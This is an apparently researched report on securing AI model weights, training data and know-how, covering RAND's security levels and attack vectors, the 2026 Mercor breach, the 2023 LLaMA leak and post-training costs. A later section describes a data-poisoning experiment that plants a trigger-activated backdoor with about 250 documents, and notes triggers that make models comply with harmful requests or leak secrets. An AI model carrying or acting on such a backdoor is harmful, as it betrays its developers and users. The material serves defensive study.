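# Protecting AI model weights across the training pipeline: data, pretraining, post-training, auxiliary classifiers and architecture as targets

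## What a training pipeline produces and who might steal it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its abilities depend almost entirely on its weights, the billions of numbers its developer adjusts during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Companies that sell access to their best models therefore keep the weights on servers they control. Customers send text through an application programming interface (API) and get text back. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, points out that these customers cannot access the weights.

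The best-known target for theft at an AI laboratory is the model's weights. A thief might also want the data collected before training, the many partly trained versions of the model saved along the way, the smaller models trained to guard the large one, or the engineers' knowledge of how they did it, whether written down or only remembered. A rival company, a criminal and an intelligence service would each want different items from this list, and a security team with a limited budget has to decide which to guard most closely.

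### From raw data to a running product

Most developers of leading models keep all of this private. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, published nearly all of it for its Olmo 3 models. According to InfoQ's *Olmo 3 Release Provides Full Transparency into Model Development and Training* (2025), the release includes checkpoints, training datasets and tools for every stage of development. It can therefore serve as a list of what a more secretive developer has to protect.

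Work on a model like this starts with gathering a very large body of text and code. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, notes that developers often scrape this data from public websites or buy it from commercial aggregators. Engineers then filter the text, remove duplicates and decide how much of each kind to use. A tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean lists several such mixes for Olmo 3, including one of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) weighted towards mathematics, science and code, and another of about 50 billion tokens that includes long documents. This stage produces the datasets, the code that cleaned them, and the recipe for combining them. Developers may guard the recipe more closely than the rest, since a competitor can scrape much of the same web.

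Pretraining comes next. The developer fixes the network's architecture (the number and size of its layers and how they connect) and gives its weights arbitrary starting values. The network then predicts the next token in the collected text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, usually with the extra data needed to resume training after a crash. A long run can leave many checkpoint files, any of which someone could copy. The last one is the pretrained or base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. RAND cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023, and says the weights of such models take up terabytes.

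Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the usual steps. People write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which answer they would prefer. Reinforcement learning shifts the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. For tasks with answers that software can check, the result of the check can serve as the reward. The developer also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests during post-training. The whole process produces example answers, preference ratings, a reward model, another series of checkpoints and the finished weights.

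The finished weights are only part of a product. RUSI (2026), the British defence and security institute, distinguishes the model, meaning the trained network with its architecture and weights, from the larger system a developer builds around it. That system often includes auxiliary classifiers, which screen the main model's inputs, outputs or internal activity. Shah and colleagues describe several kinds. A probe is a very small network that reads the main model's internal activations and can be retrained quickly with little compute. A custom classifier is a language model trained to output a probability of harm. It takes more compute to run than a probe but can detect subtler patterns. Developers can also prompt an ordinary language model to judge a conversation. Probes and custom classifiers have their own weights and training data, which also need guarding.

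Every stage of the pipeline also produces techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls these "algorithmic insights" and distinguishes them from weights and raw data. Examples include a new way of cleaning data, a better training algorithm and a trick that makes the finished model cheaper to run. A thief could look for the same insight in several places, since a training recipe may exist as code on a developer's laptop, in internal documentation and in the memories of a few researchers.

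### Theft and tampering

Security engineers call theft a loss of confidentiality, because someone has read or copied what they should not have. They call tampering a loss of integrity, because someone has changed something its owner still trusts. An attacker might plant documents in the training data so that the model misbehaves when a certain phrase appears in its input, edit the weights directly, or adjust a classifier so that it flags less.

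A thief leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and the owner cannot recover the copies once they circulate. A tamperer depends on the owner not noticing, because an owner who notices and has kept a clean checkpoint can return to it. Defences against theft and tampering only partly overlap. Strict control over who can open a file helps against both. Encryption stops a thief from reading a dataset, but it doesn't help if someone poisoned the data before the developer bought it. The developer also needs records of where the data came from and tests of how the trained model behaves.

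RAND's two reports deal almost entirely with theft. The 2024 report leaves data poisoning out of its list of attacks because it is less likely to be part of a plan to steal weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include poisoning only as a means of theft. An attacker could poison training data so that a trigger makes the deployed model collect its owner's secrets or leak them.

### Google DeepMind's claim about what to protect first

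In their section on securing model weights, Shah and colleagues write that developers should in principle protect every stage from data through pretraining to post-training, including the auxiliary classifiers, and the architecture as well as the weights. But they expect an attacker to go first for the post-trained weights, which they call the "likely most immediate target".

They do not argue for this ranking but refer the reader to RAND's 2024 report, which gives reasons for concentrating on weights. Weights combine everything that was expensive about the model: the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. Reproducing them requires all of those inputs again, while a thief needs only the computing power to run the model (RAND's estimate in 2024 was less than half a cent per thousand tokens) and the architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of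 the weights.

RAND also thinks weights are easier to defend than the architecture or training data. A file of several terabytes is hard to move unnoticed, and most people who work with a model do not need to read the whole file. The architecture is simple enough for an engineer to memorize, and many engineers need to know it. Training data often come from public or commercial sources, so the laboratory never had exclusive control of them.

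These are good reasons to prioritize protecting weights over data and architecture. They are much weaker reasons to rank finished weights above pretrained ones, since both come from the same expensive run and take up about the same disk space. That ranking needs separate evidence, and the 2024 leak of the Miqu model provides some.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that a stolen weight file gives the thief a capability that can be used immediately, without further research. But they argue that some insights are, in certain respects, worth more than any single model, because a better training method improves every model the thief builds afterwards. This holds only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use the method, or has a buyer who does. So a state with a large AI programme might reasonably prefer the method, while a criminal group with a few rented servers would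 have little use for it except to sell it.

For protecting the models, Shah and colleagues propose defences in three layers:

- **Identity and access control** means that only people who need access to a part of the system get it, only for as long as they need it and only after strong proof of identity, while a dedicated team watches for unusual use.
- **Environment hardening** means securing and monitoring the machines and software around the model from pretraining to everyday use, with a narrow interface for outside applications and tools that detect exfiltration, the movement of stolen data out of the owner's systems.
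- **Encrypted processing** means keeping the weights encrypted even while the model runs, usually with the help of special hardware, so that an intruder on the server still cannot read them.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

How much protection a laboratory needs depends on which attackers it expects. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines five matching security levels (SL).

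| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching level, with one measure it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1: multifactor authentication |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: weights stay on servers, never on local devices |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: staff use the weights only through software that hinders copying |
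| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5: weights in storage sit on a completely isolated network |

The classes describe operations, not organisations. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so a laboratory's exposure to such a state depends on how much the state wants its model. OC3 includes both crime syndicates and disgruntled employees. An employee has far fewer resources than a syndicate but starts with inside access, and RAND groups the two because robust defence against either costs about the same.

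The levels are cumulative. RAND says a system at SL1 can "likely" thwart amateurs, and it uses the same word for each level up to SL4. At SL5, it says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart the few attacks that the strongest states care about most. RAND requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 it concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since begun to turn SL5 into a standard for AI data centres in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

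RAND based these lines on the literature and on interviews with 32 experts in AI, information security and insider threats, not on measurement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### Thirty-eight ways in

The 2024 report also lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Fifteen of them, in four categories, are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code on the victim's machines, compromising passwords and other credentials, undermining the access control system, or bypassing it (such as by finding a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights). Five are specific to AI, including distillation, in which the attacker trains a new model on the original's answers,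 and extracting a model through its API.

Some of the other 18 vectors would not occur to a software company. Three involve unusual access to data or networks, such as picking up the electromagnetic signals that equipment leaks. Seven are physical, ranging from planting a small device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Three use suppliers, and five use people, through bribery, extortion or placing a candidate in a job. RAND included a vector if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that were not public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 vectors for algorithmic insights, six of them specific to that asset, such as looking over a researcher's shoulder or getting one to talk.

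An attack's chance of success depends heavily on who attempts it. In the press release for the 2024 report, RAND (2024) gave the example of finding and exploiting a vulnerability in the machine-learning software that a model runs on. An amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of success, while the most capable state would have a more than 80 percent chance.

These figures are rough syntheses of expert opinion, and the experts agreed that the AI-specific vectors were especially uncertain. Each estimate is for one operation against an average technology company with SL1 security, so a better-defended laboratory should do better, and one that many people attack should do worse. If ten attackers each had an independent 10 percent chance, at least one would succeed about 65 percent of the time. Success here means real progress towards the weights, though several obstacles may remain.

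For eight of the 38 vectors, RAND's experts rated the attack as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A laboratory can leave those eight alone only if it is planning for criminals and disgruntled staff rather than states. No laboratory can make up for a gap in one category of attack by spending more on another. Excellent protection against hackers does not help a laboratory if an employee takes a bribe or a supplier keeps sensitive information on a poorly defended server. The risk from suppliers is greatest for training data, which laboratories often buy.

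## The Mercor breach of 2026: training data as a target

In late March 2026, intruders broke into Mercor, a San Francisco company that makes training data for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not have to enter those companies' own networks. RAND ranked training data below weights partly because so much of it comes from public or commercial sources. Mercor's data are also commercial, but a competitor cannot scrape them from the web, so the breach is a fair test of how far RAND's argument applies.

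### What Mercor made for the laboratories

Mercor started in 2023 as a hiring tool. It now recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers and journalists and pays them to write and grade material for post-training. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, laboratories need this material because they scraped most of the web many training runs ago, and their models still struggle in fields where good written material is scarce. Little of how a radiologist or corporate lawyer works is on the web, so laboratories have to pay for that knowledge.

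Each project has a code name. In one called Chordus, according to the French technology site Clubic, contractors taught Meta's models to check their answers against several web sources. Futurism reports that Mercor doesn't tell its contractors whose model they are training. That limits what any one contractor can leak, but Mercor holds the projects of all its customers, who compete with each other.

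The work is expensive. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from foundation model developers. It passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors. These figures come from a financial document summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026).

### Forty minutes on a public repository

The attack began two steps up Mercor's software supply chain. According to Clubic, a group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, an open-source security scanner, and used it to steal a LiteLLM maintainer's publishing credentials. LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in one format, so a machine that runs it often holds access keys for several of those companies.

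TeamPCP used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python packages. These versions collected credentials from the machines they were installed on. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* says they were available for roughly 40 minutes.

LiteLLM gets 97 million downloads a month, according to Clubic, or about 90,000 every 40 minutes at an even rate. Many of those downloads would have been older versions that programs requested by number, so LiteLLM alone must have infected fewer machines than that. The malware researchers at vx-underground estimated that TeamPCP took data from 500,000 machines across its whole campaign, including Trivy.

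Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracked the campaign day by day, lists Mercor as the first organisation to confirm publicly that it was a victim. TeamPCP had said it would work with extortion groups to make money from the stolen data, and a group calling itself Lapsus$ put Mercor's files up for sale.

### Claimed, confirmed and unknown

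On 30 March, Lapsus$ claimed to have about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web (2026), citing court filings and the hackers' own claims, reports that the data consisted of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents.

Mercor has confirmed much less. It said that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it, that its security team had contained and remediated the incident, and that outside forensic experts were investigating. The Next Web reports that Mercor itself found 4 terabytes exposed, but TechRepublic reports that Mercor had not validated that figure. Lapsus$ had already advertised the same number, so it is safer to treat it as the thieves' claim.

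The code, database and videos in the breakdown already add up to a little over 4 terabytes, and none of them is described as a customer's dataset. The thieves may have got few finished datasets, or the datasets may be inside one of the listed items, most likely the source code, because a training task of the kind Mercor sells is often itself a piece of software. TechCrunch journalists who saw a sample found material referring to Slack, the workplace messaging service, and videos that appeared to show Mercor's AI systems talking with contractors. This sample is too weak to support Futurism's inference that the theft "very likely" exposed Mercor's customers' secrets. Interview recordings mainly expose the person interviewed, and although Slack messages could well contain project instructions, no outsider has shown that these did.

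The most important facts about the breach are still unknown. Kannegieter says it is unclear how much annotated data or process knowledge leaked, as opposed to information about the experts. It is also unclear which laboratories' projects the files covered and whether anyone bought them. Kannegieter raises the possibility, which he labels speculation, that more capable hackers were inside Mercor as well.

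The customers had to act without knowing any of this. Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, and contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log hours. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether its proprietary training data had leaked. Google assessed the extent of the incident, and Anthropic did not comment. Clubic reports that the laboratories worried more about their labelling protocols, data selection criteria and training strategies than about the personal data. The personal data may include the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people, and several contractors sued.

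Meta had still not resumed work by July, as 茄子 notes, and Dina (2026) writes in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. But Mercor earned more in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation of a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). This suggests that a data vendor can survive a serious breach commercially, though it does not show that the leak was harmless to the laboratories. Other vendors therefore have less reason to spend heavily on security unless their customers insist.

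### Less than a day's wages

Lapsus$ reportedly asked $1 million for the data, on a non-exclusive basis, which is less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day. Kannegieter, who makes this comparison, puts the daily payouts above $1.5 million, and Infinity Compliance puts them above $2 million. Mercor's accounts fit the higher figure, since two-thirds of $614 million, spread over 181 days, is about $2.3 million a day.

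The comparison shows that such data cost far more to make than to copy, but it is a poor guide to what the files were worth to a buyer. Someone who buys stolen data takes a legal risk, cannot easily inspect the data first, and may find that competitors have bought the same files. A low price would also make sense if the files contained few datasets.

### Why post-training data give away more than web text

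A thief can learn more from a laboratory's post-training data than from its scraped web pages, because someone designed each post-training item to change a particular model's behaviour. The people who wrote the web pages did not know that anyone would train a model on them, so the pages reveal little beyond the laboratory's recipe for mixing them.

An expert demonstration, such as a tax lawyer's worked answer to a difficult question, is the simplest case because a competitor who gets the file can train on it directly. The competitor also learns which questions the laboratory paid for, and the laboratory's models were probably answering those badly.

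A grading rubric contains more of the laboratory's own judgment. It is used to score tasks whose answers software cannot simply check. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of making a good slide deck. A vendor might hire management consultants and professional designers to break "good" down into criteria, grade sample decks, and check that the scores match their own opinions. A competitor with the finished rubric could see what the laboratory rewards, which would be slow and uncertain to work out from the model's behaviour alone.

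A task environment combines the rubric with a simulated workplace. For the slide deck, the vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint that a model can operate. The model makes many decks in it, and each deck is scored against the rubric. For programming, ChinaTalk describes vendors buying companies' code repositories, including the bugs and the engineers' later fixes. The developer gives the model the code from before a fix and tests whether the model can repair it.

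Most of the work in building an environment goes into details that a buyer cannot see from a description. The model learns nothing from tasks so hard that every attempt fails or so easy that every attempt succeeds, and a badly written grader can reward the wrong behaviour. ChinaTalk cites one estimate that the model's attempts take more than 70 percent of the time in this kind of post-training, so a competitor who starts with environments that already work avoids a lot of wasted computing.

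These advantages have limits. The data are useless without a capable base model and the means to train it, and a task calibrated for one model may be too easy or too hard for another. The data also lose value with age. ChinaTalk notes that a developer can eventually use a newer model to generate similar examples for much less than a vendor would charge. These limits support Shah and colleagues' choice to put the finished weights first. But for a rival laboratory that already has a good base model, a large set of tested environments could be among the more useful things to steal, and would probably be on a vendor's servers.

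### When the data leave by contract

A rival may be able to buy training data instead of stealing it. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a Forbes BiH summary of a Forbes investigation, cites industry sources who estimate that China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. That is about $1.4 million a day, more than Lapsus$ asked for all its Mercor files.

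Some of these sales are of off-the-shelf datasets, which a vendor makes once and sells to several customers. Inc. Russia puts the gross margin on such products at Micro1, a Mercor competitor, at 80 to 90 percent. ChinaTalk found at least nine American vendors selling to Chinese laboratories, and says it obtained data showing that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

Late in 2026 this became a public quarrel. Micro1's founder, Ali Ansari, said that his company does not sell to Chinese model developers and that the results of other vendors' sales were already visible in Kimi K3, a model that China's Moonshot AI had released in July. The founder of Scale AI, another data company, also criticised Mercor. By early December, Mercor's chief executive had confirmed that the company has Chinese clients, as Куликова reported in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.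 He said they bring in less than 1 percent of revenue and denied that Mercor was helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Forbes had earlier reported 2 percent for the second quarter, though the two figures may cover different periods. One percent of the $2 billion annualised revenue that Mercor reached in June would be $20 million a year. Mercor's Chinese business may also grow. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* says the company plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win customers, including Chinese developers.

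The dispute is over whether Mercor sold its customers' data or its own. If it resold work that OpenAI or Anthropic had commissioned for their exclusive use, the effect on them would be much like theft. If it sold its own off-the-shelf products, it took nothing from the laboratories, which could have paid for exclusivity. According to ChinaTalk, American laboratories may pay up to four or five times as much for an exclusive product. The evidence made public so far supports the claim that Mercor sells to Chinese clients, but it does not establish that Mercor handed over any customer's exclusive data. The most vocal accusers sell competing products.

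Exclusivity also protects less than it seems to, because a vendor that has spent months fixing a simulated PowerPoint for one customer will use what it learned to build a better one for the next. Surge AI, another large vendor, advertises environments "built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work."

Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a free-market advocacy group, wants Washington to restrict these sales. The group argues in its report that "what once had to be stolen can increasingly be purchased" (quoted in Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China*, 2026). It is making a political case, but the observation is reasonable, and a laboratory that counts only intrusions will underestimate how much of its post-training know-how reaches competitors.

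### How few documents a tamperer needs

The reports about Mercor all concern the copying of data. An intruder who can change a vendor's files, or a contractor who submits bad work on purpose, could instead poison the data, and the laboratory would unknowingly train on it.

In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether poisoning gets harder as models grow, as many people had assumed. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, say 0.1 percent, larger datasets would need proportionally more poison. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest saw more than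 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The researchers wanted to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Their trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the behaviour was to produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary training document, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and repeated every configuration three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

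The researchers measured success by comparing how random each model's continuations of ordinary passages were with and without the trigger. The backdoor did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016 percent of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model and about 0.0035 percent for the 600-million-parameter model. The attack worked about as well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger model.

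The team found the same pattern in smaller fine-tuning experiments, where they trained existing models to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the dataset. This is the more worrying result for buyers of post-training data, because one contractor might plausibly write a few hundred examples during a project.

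The experiment undermines the hope that enough clean data will dilute the poison, but the study has limits. The largest model tested had thirteen billion parameters, which is small next to a leading commercial model, and the researchers do not know whether the pattern continues at larger sizes. Gibberish is easy to teach and easy to notice, whereas a backdoor that inserts subtle flaws into code may take many more examples. The pretraining experiments also did not establish whether a backdoor would survive the full post-training of a real product. An attacker would still have to get the documents past the laboratory's filters and into the final dataset, which may be harder than writing them. The researchers did not test tampering with a grading rubric, where a single altered rule could affect the score of every attempt.

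### Defences particular to data

*Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an Atlantic Council issue brief (Sherman, 2025), argues that ordinary security practice already covers most risks to AI data, since a dataset is a file and companies have long protected files. Poisoning is one of the exceptions, because the developer has to filter the data as well as restrict access to it. The documents in the backdoor experiment would be fairly easy to filter out because they end in random tokens, but someone trying to avoid detection would write poison that reads like normal text.

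Filters will therefore miss some of it, so the developer also needs provenance records that show who made each item, when, for which project, and how it was processed. If a contractor turns out to be malicious, the developer can then find and remove everything that person wrote and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on it. Without such records, the developer might have to discard a whole dataset. The records would also help with ownership disputes. One lawsuit alleges that Mercor's practices include training customers' models on material that may belong to other companies, according to Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*. Mercor calls the claims against it speculative.

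Hashes and signatures protect a dataset after someone has checked it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. The vendor computes the dataset's hash, signs it with a private key and delivers the signed hash with the data. The laboratory recomputes the hash before each training run, and a mismatch means that the file has changed. This would catch edits an intruder makes in storage or in transit, but not poison that a contractor added before the vendor signed, or changes made by a thief who has the vendor's key. TeamPCP published its malicious versions of LiteLLM with a real maintainer's credentials, and a signature made with a stolen key would look just as genuine.

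Laboratories can also divide a sensitive project among several vendors, for example by having one write the tasks and another the rubrics. A breach at either would then reveal only part of the method. However, the laboratory has more companies to vet, and there are more places where something can go wrong. Dividing the work also helps less if all the vendors depend on the same software, because one compromised library can expose them all at once.

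Sherman advises companies choosing vendors to "Know Your Supplier", and for data companies this has to include their staff and owners. Forbes reports in *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) that the Mercor manager in charge of the Anthropic account embezzled company money. The article describes fraud, not data theft, but the person running Anthropic's project was someone Anthropic had not hired and presumably had not vetted. A vendor's ownership can matter as much. Buteau writes in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* that when Meta took a stake in Scale AI, Google planned to take its business elsewhere because Scale's other customers feared that their plans would leak to a competitor.

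The cheapest defence against the attack on Mercor is to control software dependencies. A company can list the exact version and hash of every package it uses, so that its machines reject anything else. It can also refuse to install a new release until the release is a few days old. Either rule, applied everywhere, would have kept out the malicious versions, which were available for only 40 minutes. However, new releases often fix security holes, and waiting leaves those holes open a little longer. Most companies that wait make an exception for urgent fixes, and then someone has to decide quickly whether a fix is genuine.

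## The LLaMA leak of 2023: what stolen pretrained weights are worth

Pretraining turns the collected data into a base model, the first product of the pipeline that a thief can run. The best-known base model to leak is LLaMA, a family of models that Meta announced in February 2023 and that anyone could download by early March. People outside Meta began building on the weights almost at once, so the case gives a fair idea of what base weights were worth in 2023. Their value now depends largely on the cost of post-training them.

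### Who had the files and how they spread

LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company offered the models under a non-commercial licence to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, and decided applications case by case. Successful applicants could download the weights and run them on their own machines.

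Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the leak to 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking access requests. Someone posted a torrent on the forum 4chan. People downloading a torrent share pieces with each other, so the owner has no central server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". It sent takedown requests, and at least one copy on the code-hosting site GitHub went offline, but takedown requests don't remove copies on private disks.

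These accounts do not mention a break-in at Meta. Most likely, someone with an approved copy passed it on. RAND's SL2 already requires weights to stay on the owner's servers, but Meta had chosen to distribute copies instead. The leak therefore provides little evidence about how well a laboratory's internal defences work, but it is more useful for studying what happens after weights leak.

In a June 2023 letter (US Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and whether it had considered offering access through an API or a restricted environment on its own machines instead. Either would have let outsiders study the model without downloading the weights, though an API would have ruled out research that requires access to the network's internals.

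### What the leaked model could and could not do

Meta's technical paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reports that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger. Hobbyists soon had the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, running on cheap hardware. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* records that by 11 March someone had it working on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, at ten seconds per token. Two days later it was running on a phone. To make it fit, programmers had stored each weight in four bits, which shrinks the model to about 3.5 gigabytes.

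But LLaMA was awkward to use because a base model only continues text. Given an exam question, it might answer, or it might write the next question on the paper. Users had to write prompts that the answer they wanted would naturally follow. Meta also hadn't trained it to refuse much, which was an advantage for scammers. The senators' letter gives the example of a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to write and LLaMA wrote.

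### Alpaca: an instruction follower for under $600

On 13 March, ten days after the torrent appeared, a Stanford team showed that it took little work to make the smallest LLaMA follow instructions. The team had not stolen the weights, and it asked Meta for guidance before releasing any of its own, but a thief could have used the same method.

For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people. They gave samples to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model available through an API, and had it write more in the same style, which produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to imitate the answers, which took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost less than $100.

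Alpaca's five student authors compared its answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The margin of error for 179 comparisons is about seven percentage points either way, and the test consisted of single requests for things like emails and social media posts. Alpaca also made plain factual errors, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The team later took its public demo down, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

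Even so, the experiment showed that most of what a user wanted was already in the base model, and that a few hours of training it to imitate another model's answers were enough to bring it out. However, the $600 excludes the two expensive parts, Meta's pretraining and OpenAI's work on the model that wrote the answers.

### What it costs to finish a base model now

Post-training has grown since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as moderately compute-intensive and highly labour-intensive, but published figures vary widely. *EngGPT2* (2026) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) cover models trained from scratch. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) covers one whose developers continued the pretraining of an existing model.

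Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also started from the weights of Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI had released openly. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* give Cursor's figures for two successive models.

| Model | Earlier training | Later training | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 (*EngGPT2*) | 235,000 GPU-hours of pretraining | 4,000 GPU-hours of post-training | Under 2% |
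| Olmo 3 32B (Ettinger and colleagues) | About 47 days of pretraining | About 9 days of post-training | 16% |
| Indic model (*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*) | 35,000 GPU-hours of continued pretraining | 17,200 of supervised tuning, 763 of reinforcement learning | 34%, leaving out the original pretraining |
| Composer 2 (eWeek) | Kimi K2.5 | Cursor's own training | About 75% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | Kimi K2.5 | Cursor's own training | 85% |

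The Cursor figures should be read with caution, because the company confirmed that it had used Kimi only after users noticed references to it, and so had a reason to stress its own contribution. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also shows that this contribution was not all post-training, since it describes continued pretraining on a large body of code before reinforcement learning. Still, if both percentages are roughly right, Cursor used about three times the base model's compute on the first version and nearly six times on the second. The extra work improved results on Cursor's own coding benchmark, where Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 percent on the harder tasks and Composer 2, built on the same base, scored 52.2 percent.

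EngGPT2's post-training cost about €8,000 at the developers' rate of €2 per GPU-hour. The Olmo team's post-training took nine days on 1,024 chips, which comes to about $440,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That includes repeated runs to find good settings, which a thief would also need. The total is several hundred times what Alpaca cost, and the Olmo model, at 32 billion parameters, is small beside a leading commercial one.

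Post-training also accounts for a larger share of GPU-hours, which are what a thief pays for, than of arithmetic operations. In reinforcement learning the model generates its attempts one token at a time, which leaves much of each chip idle. EngGPT2's post-training took 1.6 percent of the GPU-hours but only about 0.6 percent of the operations.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment that may help explain why developers spend so much on pretraining. The researchers fixed a total compute budget, took checkpoints from different points in pretraining, and used the remaining compute for reinforcement learning. With a small budget, it was best to use nearly all the compute for pretraining, because reinforcement learning could not make up for a weak starting point. With larger budgets, the best split moved towards reinforcement learning. Someone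 who steals a strong base model avoids paying for pretraining and can put the whole budget into reinforcement learning.

This trend may not continue indefinitely. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a simplified mathematical model in which pretraining always gets the largest share of an optimal budget, and the best share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls as the budget grows.

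The thief also needs training data and task environments to post-train a stolen base model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used standard post-training algorithms, and it attributes essentially all of the gains to better data and environments. These don't come with the stolen model, although a thief could buy some of them from data vendors.

Stealing a base model also spares the thief the trial runs that went into pretraining, though not those needed for post-training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models, pretraining and post-training together, took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the figures were 22.6 and 12.3 percent in roughly the following year. The rest went to trial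 runs, data generation and models that were never released.

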